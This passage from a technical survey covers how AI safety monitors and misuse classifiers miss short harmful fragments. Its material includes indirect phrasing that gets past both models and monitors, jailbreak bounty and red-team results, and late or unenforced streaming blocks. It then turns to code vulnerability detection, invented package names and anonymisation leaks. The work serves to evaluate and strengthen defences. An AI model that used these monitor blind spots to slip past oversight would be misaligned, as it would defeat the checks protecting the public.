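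In September 2026, Karne's *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* measured this overlap. The study phrased each of 647 harmful requests at three levels of directness without changing what it asked for, then gave each version to Gemma 4 31B eight times. Gemma complied at least once with 12 of the bluntest versions and 340 of the least direct. Karne then set seven monitors to flag 1% of ordinary chats and checked whether they caught the requests that Gemma answered.

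The table shows the percentage of the least direct versions that each monitor flagged:

| Monitor | Of the 307 Gemma refused | Of the 340 Gemma answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard, which compares activations with known examples | 66% | 24% |

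Every monitor did better on the requests that Gemma would have refused anyway. The less direct requests often still drew harmful answers, so mildness alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Gemma refused 344 requests in the bluntest wording but answered them in a softer one. Karne graded the answers against the original requests, and for 86% of the 344, two graders both rated at least one answer harmful.

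The problem doesn't show up in the usual measures. Most of the monitors had an AUROC above 0.85 because they still ranked harmful requests above ordinary chats most of the time. Combining monitors helped little. Karne tested combinations that flagged a request if any of their monitors did. With the false positive rate held at 1%, no pair beat the best single monitor, and all seven together did worse than that monitor.

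This seems to happen because Gemma and the monitors both treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. Karne found that their internal harm signals weakened as the wording of the same request became less direct.

All seven monitors judged the request, so the study doesn't measure whether they would notice a hazardous fragment in an answer. If an output guard and the safety reward model both respond to how dangerous a text sounds, step Y might get past both because it reads like ordinary chemistry.

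Retraining removed much of the overlap. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful requests at all three levels of directness and on harmless requests phrased in the same three ways. Among held-out requests that were answered, the share it caught rose from 24% to 89%. Adding harmless prompts that sound dangerous, a common remedy for false alarms, worked less well because it taught the guard to discount indirect phrasing.

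## What is known from classifiers in commercial use

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run classifiers on conversations with their commercial models. Their published results come from real traffic, prepared test sets and paid attempts to defeat the safeguards, and cover far more conversations than the experiments described so far. They are most informative about false alarms and much less informative about small harmful details that the classifiers missed.

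### What developers can and can't count

Nearly all traffic is harmless, so a developer can find an upper limit on false alarms by counting flags. If a classifier flags 500 of a million answers, at most 500 are false alarms, and staff could read all 500 to find out how many are.

Any harm the classifier missed is among the other 999,500 answers, which nobody has a particular reason to read. Random sampling helps little when harm is rare. If one unflagged answer in 100,000 contains a hazardous fragment, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 answers for a 95% chance of finding one. They would also need to know enough chemistry or biology to recognise it.

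A second detector can reduce the reading. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next, and the same method works here. If two detectors correctly flag n₁ and n₂ harmful answers, and m answers are on both lists, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ / m.

If two detectors correctly flag 80 and 60 answers, with 48 in common, the estimated total is 100. Together they found 92 of these, so they missed about eight. But the method assumes that the detectors miss answers independently. If another 50 answers contain a dangerous quantity that neither detector can recognise, the estimate is still 100. Karne's finding that monitors tend to miss the same requests suggests that this assumption is often false.

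Developers also pay outsiders to attack their safeguards, a practice called *red-teaming*. This measures the effort needed to defeat a system, but the result depends on who takes part and what counts as a success. Anthropic has counted an attack as successful in its programmes when it produced detailed answers to most of a list of questions, which requires much more than obtaining one decisive detail.

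### Anthropic's 2025 classifiers

Sharma and colleagues built their Constitutional Classifiers from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not discuss. Language models used the rules to write harmful and harmless training examples. One classifier checked the prompt, and a second, a streaming classifier, checked the answer as it was generated.

Anthropic trained the second classifier to predict whether the complete answer would be harmful, so it could flag an answer before any harm appeared. During training, the researchers gradually replaced the score at each token with the highest score so far. This matches how the classifier works in use, where stopping an answer can't be undone.

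Anthropic first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to look for a *universal jailbreak*, a method of getting past the safeguards that works on most questions in a subject. About 183 actively took part, with prizes of up to $15,000 on offer. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitted 113 reports. No reported jailbreak got answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

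The attackers got some harmful information. Nine reports had substantive answers to more than six questions, and success ranged from four reports for the hardest question to over 30 for the easiest. The prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable commercially.

Many of the high-scoring answers were long and full of tangents, and Sharma and colleagues believe they were much less useful than their scores indicated. A score that counts topics can therefore also be too high when an answer is long and vague.

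An improved version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, stopped over 95% of a new set of automated attacks. The model's own training stopped only 14%. The false alarms depended heavily on the subject:

| Harmless material | Blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% more than the model already refused |
| 1,000 users' queries about chemistry | 3.4% more than the model already refused |
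| School and college chemistry questions | 1.50% |
| Graduate-level chemistry questions | 26.05% |

On ordinary traffic, the classifiers blocked about 19 extra conversations out of 5,000. The bottom row is more relevant to the student who asks about compound X, because it shows that they blocked a quarter of difficult but harmless chemistry questions. They were probably reacting partly to the subject, and could easily flag the student's answer with or without step Y. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes while catching the same share of attacks, so Sharma and colleagues attribute the problem to limited ability and expect it to shrink.

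### Whether the block comes in time

A streaming classifier, like Any-Depth Alignment, can correctly flag an answer but stop it too late to hold back a short fragment. Sharma and colleagues tested this on about 10,000 answers that automated attacks had drawn from the model. The improved system blocked 96.70% of the attempts. When the output classifier had blocked an answer, they cut it at the token that first crossed the threshold, leaving only what a user would have seen. A language model then compared each cut answer with an unprotected model's answer to the same question. It judged 117 of the cut answers harmful, or 1.17% of all attempts.

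This is the closest that any developer's published results come to showing how much harmful content reaches the user before a block. The figure is reassuringly low, but it is a share of all 10,000 attempts, including those that the input classifier stopped before the answer began. Judging the output classifier's timing would require dividing 117 by the number of answers it cut, which Sharma and colleagues don't give. If it cut 2,000 answers, for example, nearly 6% of them had already shown the user something harmful.

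They also don't state how much harmful content a cut-off answer had to contain for the grader to count it as harmful. If the two-item minimum from their main automated test applied here, an answer cut off right after one hazardous quantity would have counted as harmless.

The attacks also targeted ten plainly harmful questions, so most of the answers probably contained signs of harm that the classifier could detect from the first sentence. The student's answer about compound X contains no such signs before step Y. Until then, the best prediction is that the answer will be harmless, and the classifier has only the length of the fragment to change that prediction.

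Even a timely flag is useless if the software doesn't act on it. During the prize programme, one report at first seemed to show that a participant had completely defeated the prototype. Anthropic traced the result to a software error that let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, more than six times the length of the 20-token fragment.

A more informative test would record how many tokens pass between the start of the harm and the flag. This is possible with datasets that mark where the harm begins, such as the one behind HaloGuard 2.0. Operators could also use the results to decide how long to hold text back. If nearly all flags came within 30 tokens, a delay of that length would hide almost all the harm that the classifier detects.

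### The January 2026 system

Anthropic redesigned its classifiers because some attacks scattered or disguised harmful content, making it hard to recognise from the prompt or the answer alone. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate prompt and answer classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which judges the answer together with its prompt while the model is writing. This took 50% more compute, so they looked for a way to screen most of the traffic with less.

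In the final version, a probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations during every exchange. If its score is high enough, a larger classifier, built from the Claude Haiku 4.5 model, examines the exchange too. The final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Anthropic ran this system on real traffic for a month from 1 December 2025 as a *shadow deployment*, which normally means that the developer records the verdicts without enforcing them. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal. The larger classifier therefore cleared about 99% of what the probe passed to it.

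The arrangement should help catch small harmful fragments, because the probe can have a low threshold and send even faint signals to the larger classifier without annoying many users. But the larger classifier never checks what the probe lets through, and the probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, which can weaken the signal from a very short fragment.

In their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on scores from another of their classifiers, so the probe could also have learned to miss whatever that classifier missed. But labels from the original synthetic data worked about as well, which suggests the choice of labels made little difference overall.

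They red-teamed four designs in turn, with these results:

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

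The new design uses far less compute, but most of the drop in refusals came from something else. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%.

Security probably improved, but the improvement is hard to measure because successful attacks were so rare. If the final design were no better than the first, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The combined results for the three newer designs are stronger evidence of improvement, with eight vulnerabilities in nearly a million attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first design. They don't show which of the three is best, particularly since the questions and payments changed during testing.

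Results also depend on who the attackers are. Nobody in the prize programme found a way to make the third design answer every target question in as much detail as an unprotected model. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is also not a false negative rate, and it doesn't measure how often an isolated detail gets out. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability only if it answered more than five of the eight target questions, each with at least half of an unprotected model's rubric score. They would not count an attack that got full answers to five questions, or one that got a single decisive quantity for all eight.

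#### Counting a late flag as a success

Cunningham and colleagues also compared their classifiers on about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier red-teaming. They graded the complete answer for harm, but counted the defence as successful if the classifier flagged the exchange at any point.

If a 1,000-token answer has a hazardous fragment at tokens 301 to 320 and a classifier flags the answer at token 900, the user has already had the fragment for 580 tokens, yet the defence counts as a success. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their scoring "may underestimate the attack success rate". Their method is convenient because each answer needs grading only once, however many classifiers they compare. Cutting each answer at its flag and grading the text before it, as in the 2025 timing test, would remove this error but require new grades for each classifier and threshold.

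The rubric threshold creates a second gap. An answer with a single hazardous item counts as harmless, so the attack is scored as a failure, and the reported success rate would be the same whether or not the classifier detected the item.

On the stored exchanges, combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than using either alone. The probe's scores also agreed less closely with the larger classifier's than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Karne found that adding monitors helped little, but Anthropic's result suggests that a monitor based on activations can contribute something that another text classifier can't, at least for requests that attackers wrote to obtain harmful answers.

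### First-stage filters at Google and OpenAI

Kramár and colleagues, whose research informed the probes Google deployed, studied only prompts, so their work offers no evidence on dangerous details that first appear in an answer. They do explain how they weighed false alarms against missed attacks.

They chose each probe's threshold by minimizing a weighted error on validation data:

(50 × false positive rate on ordinary prompts + 5 × false negative rate on attacks) / 55.

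Under this formula, lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if it catches more than ten additional percentage points of attacks for each extra point of false alarms. Google's weights are still compatible with taking each missed attack very seriously, because the formula uses rates and attacks are very rare. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a single missed attack adds as much to the error as 1,000 false alarms.

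The false alarm rate again depended on the subject of the prompt. On test data, the selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks. Kramár and colleagues also tried sending prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash when the probe's score was inconclusive. When they sent about 8% of prompts, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the uncertainty was large.

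OpenAI divides the work differently, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A fast first model determines only whether content is related to biology, and a second system that uses more compute examines the content that is. The first model doesn't have to recognise a hazardous fragment, so a long answer about a virus goes to the second system even if its one dangerous detail sounds routine. The filter is less suitable when the fragment is the only biological part of a long text on something else, because the first model may then miss it.

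Anthropic's probe, in contrast, detects attempts to get past the safeguards. This makes it more selective, but it may pick up less signal when the answer to an innocent question happens to include a dangerous detail.

In either arrangement, harm has to be recognised twice. If the first stage passes on a proportion r₁ of harmful content and the second catches a proportion r₂ of what it receives, the system catches

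r₁ × r₂.

If a topic filter flags 95% of harmful texts and a detailed monitor then catches 90% of those, the whole system catches 85.5%. A developer who publishes recall for one stage should therefore also publish it for the whole system, preferably broken down by harm share (the fraction of the text that carries the harm), since the two stages are likely to miss different texts.

### What Anthropic disclosed in 2026

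When a safeguard is triggered in Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the system passes the query to a less capable model instead of refusing it. At first it did this for nearly all biology questions. Since Fable 5 didn't answer those questions, a classifier didn't have to find one dangerous sentence in its answers, which avoided part of the problem.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The earlier 0.05% is a share of queries, so the two figures aren't comparable. If each query independently had a 0.05% chance of being flagged, a session of 20 queries would have about a 1% chance of at least one flag.

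The broad block frustrated many people with legitimate questions, and in August Anthropic narrowed it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company consulted experts, rewrote the classifier's rules to spell out which harmless uses were exempt, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology queries went to the weaker model about 85% less often. The company also checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful content and on research with both good and bad uses, but it didn't report how often the classifier failed to trigger.

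The classifier's task is harder than it was when almost all of biology was off limits and it only had to recognise the subject. It now has to distinguish questions about laboratory results from questions about toxicology or molecular design, which Anthropic still sends to the weaker model. Anthropic also keeps a *safety margin*, a range of probably harmless content that it blocks as a precaution. The margin gives some protection against details that the classifier wouldn't recognise as dangerous, if they come up in a conversation close to a restricted subject.

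Fable 5 also got a new classifier after a jailbreak prompted US export controls. The classifier blocks that jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic already knew about the technique and could train against it, so the figure doesn't show how well the classifier blocks attacks or details that nobody has listed.

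Another approach is to consider who is asking. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two releases, which came out in November, share an underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. This resembles the selective sharing that proved unworkable for the bird flu papers in 2012.

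Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since written that the company paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the passage from his essay of 30 November. Amodei doesn't specify in that passage whether the classifiers missed too much harm, raised too many false alarms or were too easy to defeat.

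The same essay, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), describes outside evaluators who work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. CyberScoop names METR, SecureBio and Accenture. With suitable permission and privacy protections, such evaluators could measure what published reports leave out by having specialists read unflagged answers on sensitive subjects, including many that scored just below the threshold. They would also need a random sample of low-scoring answers, because a harmful fragment that the classifier doesn't recognise at all would score no higher than the harmless text around it.

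## Single lines and names in generated code

Security engineers have long dealt with code in which a single line causes the harm. In the 400-line booking system, the line that exposes customers' records is 0.25% of the program. Researchers who build tools to find such lines have had to develop ways to test whether a tool detects the line itself or relies on the code around it. They mostly use code written by humans, but much of their method would also work for AI answers.

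### What a label on a whole function hides

Most datasets for this work label code by the *function*, a named block that does one job. Researchers usually collect *patches*, the edits developers make to fix security flaws, and label every function that a patch changed as vulnerable. Each whole-output label covers perhaps a hundred lines. A detector can match many of these labels by learning that certain projects, or functions that handle a lot of memory, tend to have flaws, without learning what separates a safe memory operation from an unsafe one.

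Many of the labels are also wrong, because developers often change unrelated code in the same patch. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) cite a manual check of BigVul, a popular dataset, which found that only 25% of the functions labelled vulnerable were vulnerable. For their own dataset, PrimeVul, they removed duplicates and used stricter labelling rules, which were right in 86–92% of the cases they checked.

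StarCoder2, a language model for code, scored an F1 of 0.68 on BigVul after training on it. The same model scored 0.03 on PrimeVul, and training on PrimeVul raised this only to 0.18. Flaws are rarer in PrimeVul, which lowers F1 for any detector, so lost shortcuts can't explain the whole drop. Accuracy is no better a measure. StarCoder2 classified 97% of PrimeVul's test functions correctly, but fewer than 3% of them are vulnerable, so labeling every function safe would do as well.

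### The same function before and after its patch

Ding and colleagues therefore used developers' fixes as minimal-edit tests, matching 5,480 vulnerable functions with their patched versions and keeping only pairs that had at least 80% of their text in common. The detector judges each version separately, so it can flag only the vulnerable one (correct), flag both, clear both, or flag only the patched one (reversed). Both versions come from the same project and do the same job, so a detector that relies on those clues will give them the same verdict and fail the pair.

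GPT-4, with instructions to reason step by step, got 12.9% of the test pairs right, while random guessing got 22.7%. That sounds as if guessing were better, but GPT-4 reversed only 8.3% of pairs and guessing reversed 24.7%. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, show how to separate knowledge from luck. If a detector flags every function with the same probability p, whatever the code, then on average

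correct pairs = reversed pairs = p(1 − p).

The *net score* is the correct share minus the reversed share, which is zero for such a detector. GPT-4's net score was 4.6 percentage points, so it had learned only a little about the flaws.

Cichoń and Dmitruk then tested 68 newer models, giving each one a function without the rest of the program. The table shows four of them on 1,000 pairs from several sources:

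| Model | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score | F1 by function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8 | 0.628 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 | 0.672 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 21.7 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 6.8 | 0.524 |

GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 score here and nearly the lowest share of correct pairs. It flagged almost everything, and on a test with equal numbers of vulnerable and patched functions, a detector that ignores the code has an expected F1 of

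2p / (1 + 2p),

which reaches 0.67 when it flags every function. A developer who compared only F1 scores would mostly learn how readily each model raises an alarm.

Of the 68 models, 64 gave the two versions the same verdict more often than they would have if the verdicts were independent. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the text common to both versions determines the verdict. A guard that judged the student's answer by its subject, and gave the same verdict with or without step Y, would also produce this pattern. However, some pairs may be impossible to judge from the function alone, and nobody measured how well people do on them.

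The models' activations contained more information than their written verdicts. A linear probe typically gave the vulnerable version the higher score in 78% of pairs of nearly equal length. The verdicts of the six models that Cichoń and Dmitruk probed ranked only 50–57% of all pairs correctly. But the probe seems to have learned to recognise the kind of code that patches add. It did little better than chance on 125 pairs where the patch had removed code instead.

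Results have improved since. In *SBVUL*, Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 200 of PrimeVul's pairs between August and October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 got 42% right and reversed only 2.5%, whereas Opus 4.8 had got 9% right on another sample of PrimeVul pairs. The set-ups differed, however, because Pinzger and colleagues let the model search the rest of the program and used a second agent to check what the first one flagged. Ding and colleagues had argued that a single function often doesn't contain enough information, so the added context probably accounts for some of the gain. *TREAT* (2025) conflicts with all of these results, reporting 90.8% for GPT-4.1, an older model. That figure is so much higher that a difference in method seems more likely than a difference in skill.

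### Scoring the line as well as the function

Even a correct pair doesn't prove that a model found the flaw. Pinzger and colleagues therefore marked the statements an attacker could exploit in each vulnerable function. A statement is a single instruction, which may take up several lines. A language model proposed the statements, and two researchers checked each one. Of the 200 functions, 118 had only one exploitable statement. Together, the marked statements make up about 1% of the lines, so this is one of the few datasets in which the harmful share is small and known.

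At the statement level, a model got credit only if it picked a marked statement and an LLM grader accepted its explanation.

| Model | Vulnerable functions flagged | Patched functions flagged | F1 by function | F1 by statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 | 42% | 23% | 0.505 | 0.264 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 84% | 61% | 0.684 | 0.292 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 59% | 37% | 0.598 | 0.300 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94% | 54% | 0.756 | 0.414 |

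DeepSeek looks clearly better than Sonnet when scored by function, but the two are level when scored by statement. DeepSeek flagged more functions of both kinds, which helps its function score much more than its statement score.

The statement scores are lower but harder to reach by luck. Flagging every function would give an F1 of 0.67, only slightly below DeepSeek's 0.684, while flagging every line would give about 0.01. Opus 5.5 flagged 187 of the 200 vulnerable functions but identified an exploitable statement in only 146. The other 41 count as full successes in the function-level score, although for some of them the model named the cause in its explanation but pointed to a different line.

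The 54% figure for patched functions may also make Opus 5.5 look worse than it is. Pinzger and colleagues counted every alarm on a patched function as false, although such a function can still have other flaws. When they counted only alarms about the flaw the patch had fixed, and accepted a correct explanation on any line, Opus 5.5 got 75.5% of the pairs right. More than half of its alarms on patched functions must therefore have been about something else, and some of those may have been correct.

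Which line to mark isn't always obvious. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) recommends pairs partly because the patch shows where the relevant code is, but Pinzger and colleagues found that the patch touched no exploitable statement in 113 of the 200 functions. Developers often fix a dangerous operation by adding a check before it, so a test that marks only the changed lines would penalise a model for pointing at the operation itself. The researchers also had to replace four pairs in which the flaw was a missing statement whose effects appeared only in other functions.

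*SecVulEval* (Ahmed, Shiri Harzevili and colleagues, 2025), an older benchmark, shows a similar gap between the two kinds of score. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an F1 of 0.54 by function and 0.24 by statement. The vulnerable functions that Claude caught had a median length of 33 lines, compared with 71 for those it missed, and the other four models showed the same pattern. Dilution could explain this, but so could the greater complexity of long functions. An insertion test, which would add harmless code to the same function, could separate the two explanations.

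### Finding flaws and judging code

These scores seem hard to reconcile with what AI agents now do in practice. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) reports that systems at a competition final in August 2025 found 18 previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source software. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models found 146 previously unknown flaws in the core of Windows, without access to its source code. The survey *SoK* (2026) concludes that agents have found, confirmed and patched flaws in real software without human help. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that 271 flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos had "almost no false positives", according to a May 2026 headline that *MobileCybench* (2026) cites.

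Part of the explanation is that an agent able to run code can test its claims. If it predicts that a certain input will crash a program, it can run the program with that input and drop the claim if the program doesn't crash. Pinzger and colleagues' agents could only read and search the code, and they often raised alarms that such a test might have ruled out.

A count of discovered flaws also doesn't give a false negative rate, because nobody knows how many flaws there were to find. An agent that finds 146 may have missed ten or a thousand. The agent can concentrate on the flaws it is good at finding, while a guard has to judge every answer it receives. Strong results in finding flaws therefore don't guarantee that the same model, acting as a guard, would notice one bad line in the booking system.

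### Names of packages that don't exist

Sometimes the hazardous fragment is just a name. Programmers install *packages*, ready-made pieces of code, by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes invent a plausible name for a package that doesn't exist. Normally the installation fails and the programmer looks for the right package. But anyone can publish on these registries, so an attacker who learns which names models tend to invent can publish malicious software under one of them. The line that would have failed then installs the attacker's code, however good the rest of the program is.

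In *We Have a Package for You!*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models and compared the package names with lists from the two registries. Of 2.23 million names, 440,445 (19.7%) didn't exist. Not counting repeats, there were 205,474 invented names. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. Most of these names probably weren't in the code itself. The researchers took names from installation commands, which appeared in about 7% of the outputs, but they also asked each model which packages its code or the task required.

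An attacker benefits most from names that models invent repeatedly. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In those reruns, 43% of the names came back every time and 39% never did. People or their software also act on these suggestions. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison describes how the researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under a commonly invented name and counted 30,000 downloads in three months, though automated systems may have made some of them.

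Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the study with the same prompts and five newer models. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names the models mentioned didn't exist, and 2.2–3.4% of their answers contained at least one such name. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was no longer an outlier. Churilov took names from installation commands and from the code itself, without asking the models follow-up questions, so the rates aren't strictly comparable with those from 2024. Small models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, which fell to 11.5% when the models could look up relevant information first.

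All five models in Churilov's study invented the same 104 names, so a single malicious package under one of those names could reach users of several companies' products. Such attacks still seem to be rare. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 (about 1%) appeared on a registry within roughly six months, and at least one of those packages was malicious. The models also suggested the names of at least 23 malicious packages that the registries had already removed.

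Spracklen and colleagues point out that checking a package name against a registry fails once an attacker has published something under that name. Whether the line is hazardous can change from one day to the next while its text stays the same, so a guard that checks only the text can't reliably detect the hazard. Checking whether a package exists is also easy to get wrong. Churilov's earlier versions had counted some correct code as invented, because a package can have one name in the registry and another in a program. Correcting this and other errors lowered every model's measured rate of invented names by about a fifth.

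### From code to prose

Researchers could use the same paired design for AI answers, such as the student's answer with and without step Y. Reporting all four outcomes would expose a guard that flags everything on the subject, and asking the guard to quote the hazardous sentence would give a score similar to the statement-level one. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs, though, the patched version was longer 87.5% of the time, so a program could usually identify the vulnerable version by counting characters. Simply deleting step Y would create a similar problem, because the hazardous answer would always be longer. Researchers could avoid this by replacing the step with a harmless sentence of the same length.

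None of these studies tests whether a guard can find a hazardous line placed in an otherwise harmless AI answer. The package studies come closest because they examine what models write, but they measure how often models make the mistake, not whether a guard notices it. It would be sensible to start with programs, because researchers could add one flaw to a copy of a working AI-written program and run both copies to confirm that only one is unsafe.

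Most prose can't be checked this way. Nobody can run a paragraph of chemistry to see whether it is dangerous, and a safety test must avoid carrying out the procedure. There is also no public supply of dangerous answers with expert corrections, as there is of flawed code with patches. Specialists would have to write the labels, and they may disagree, as members of the biosecurity board did over Fouchier's bird flu paper.

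## Single identifying details in anonymised text

Anonymised text is easier to test than most prose, because a tester can try to work out who it is about. In the hospital example, the patient's story still mentioned an unusual job in a small town. If a neighbour could recognise the patient from that, deleting the name did very little to protect the patient's identity.

### Direct and indirect identifiers

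A *direct identifier* is unique to one person, such as a full name, an email address or a medical record number. An *indirect identifier* fits many people but can single someone out when combined with others. A country has many beekeepers, many people who had an operation on 3 May and many residents of a given town, but perhaps only one person who fits all three. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates that gender, date of birth and postal code together identify 63–87% of the US population.

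They also distinguish *de-identification*, which removes fixed kinds of information, from *anonymisation*, which removes anything that could lead to the person. US health privacy rules list 18 kinds of information to remove from medical records. No such list can be complete, because almost any fact about a person can become an indirect identifier.

### Fifty mentions at 98%

Suppose the patient's story has 1,000 tokens, of which 50 are identifying. A system that masks 49 of them and leaves the surname handles 999 tokens correctly, so its token accuracy is 99.9%. A system that masks nothing scores 95%.

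Counting only the identifying mentions is fairer but can still mislead. If the system masks each of the 50 with 98% reliability, and its errors are independent, the chance that it masks them all is

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36.

Nearly two-thirds of such stories would keep at least one identifying mention. For 99% of them to keep none, the system could miss only about one mention in 5,000.

Real errors aren't independent. If they cluster in a few difficult documents, more of the other documents will have no errors. But if a system can't recognise a type of identifier that appears in every document, every document will contain an error.

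Some medical studies score whole documents. *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification* reports a note-level recall of 93% for all identifiers and 99% for names. Only four of 3,000 clinical notes kept a name, and one of those names identified a patient. In *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks*, 13 of 71 reports that contained names kept part of one. Experts judged that one of the 13 revealed a direct identifier and two an indirect one, while the other ten leaks, such as stray initials, would not identify anyone. Failing a document for any surviving fragment is therefore too strict, and someone has to decide which fragments matter. Scoring by the share of identifiers removed can be too lenient. *ClinFly*, a tool for medical reports, removed 443 of 449 identifiers (99%), but three of the six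 it missed were a mother's maiden name.

### The all-mentions rule

The Text Anonymization Benchmark consists of 1,268 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Law students marked the personal information in each case and decided what to mask so that readers couldn't identify the person concerned. They classed 4.4% of the 155,006 marked mentions as direct identifiers and 63% as indirect, and left the rest readable.

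Under the benchmark's main rule, a detail counts as protected only if the system masks every mention of it. If a judgment gives a surname four times and the system masks three, ordinary recall is 75%, but a reader still learns the surname, so the detail counts as exposed. The score is

details with every mention masked / all details that the annotators masked.

Pilán and colleagues calculate recall separately for direct and indirect identifiers. They also keep each annotator's choices instead of merging them, because different sets of masks can protect the same person.

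The tests covered three systems: Presidio, a widely used tool from Microsoft; a general model that finds names, dates and numbers; and Longformer, a language model trained for the tests on the annotated cases. Precision is the proportion of tokens masked by a system that the annotators also masked.

| System | Identifying tokens masked | Direct identifiers protected | Indirect identifiers protected | Precision |
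|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 70.7% | 46.0% | 75.8% | 76.1% |
| General model | 90.6% | 94.0% | 87.4% | 44.1% |
| Longformer | 91.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 83.6% |

Presidio's worst failing was missing every court case number, since anyone can look up a case by its number. Its first figure doesn't show this because direct identifiers are rare, so missing more than half of them barely affects a combined score. The general model caught the case numbers only because they happened to fit its category for plain numbers.

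The rule sometimes has to cover a whole collection of documents. In early 2026 the US Justice Department released files on Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who had been charged with sex trafficking, and was supposed to black out his victims' names. PBS reported that Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche put the errors at ".001 percent of all the materials". The next day the department withdrew several thousand documents and other items, after lawyers complained that the release had upended the lives of nearly 100 victims, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Justice Department says it's taken down Epstein-related files* (2026). Reporters found names blacked out in one version of a file and readable in another. WYSU (2026) reported that some first names and surnames appeared in separate documents, which made them easy to put together. A check of each document on its own could have passed both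 halves of a name.

### Asking whether the person can still be found

Even perfect masking of the marked details doesn't guarantee anonymity, because a reader may infer them from the rest of the text. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, including age, location and income. Its first guess was right 85.5% of the time. After a commercial tool had removed all the places, dates, names and numbers it detected, accuracy on location fell only from about 86% to 55%. Masking helped less when the model had to infer a fact, for instance from regional slang, than when people had stated it outright.

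Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation*, applied a similar test to 144 of the benchmark's court cases. Their measure is

protection = 1 − (details a model can still infer / details in the original).

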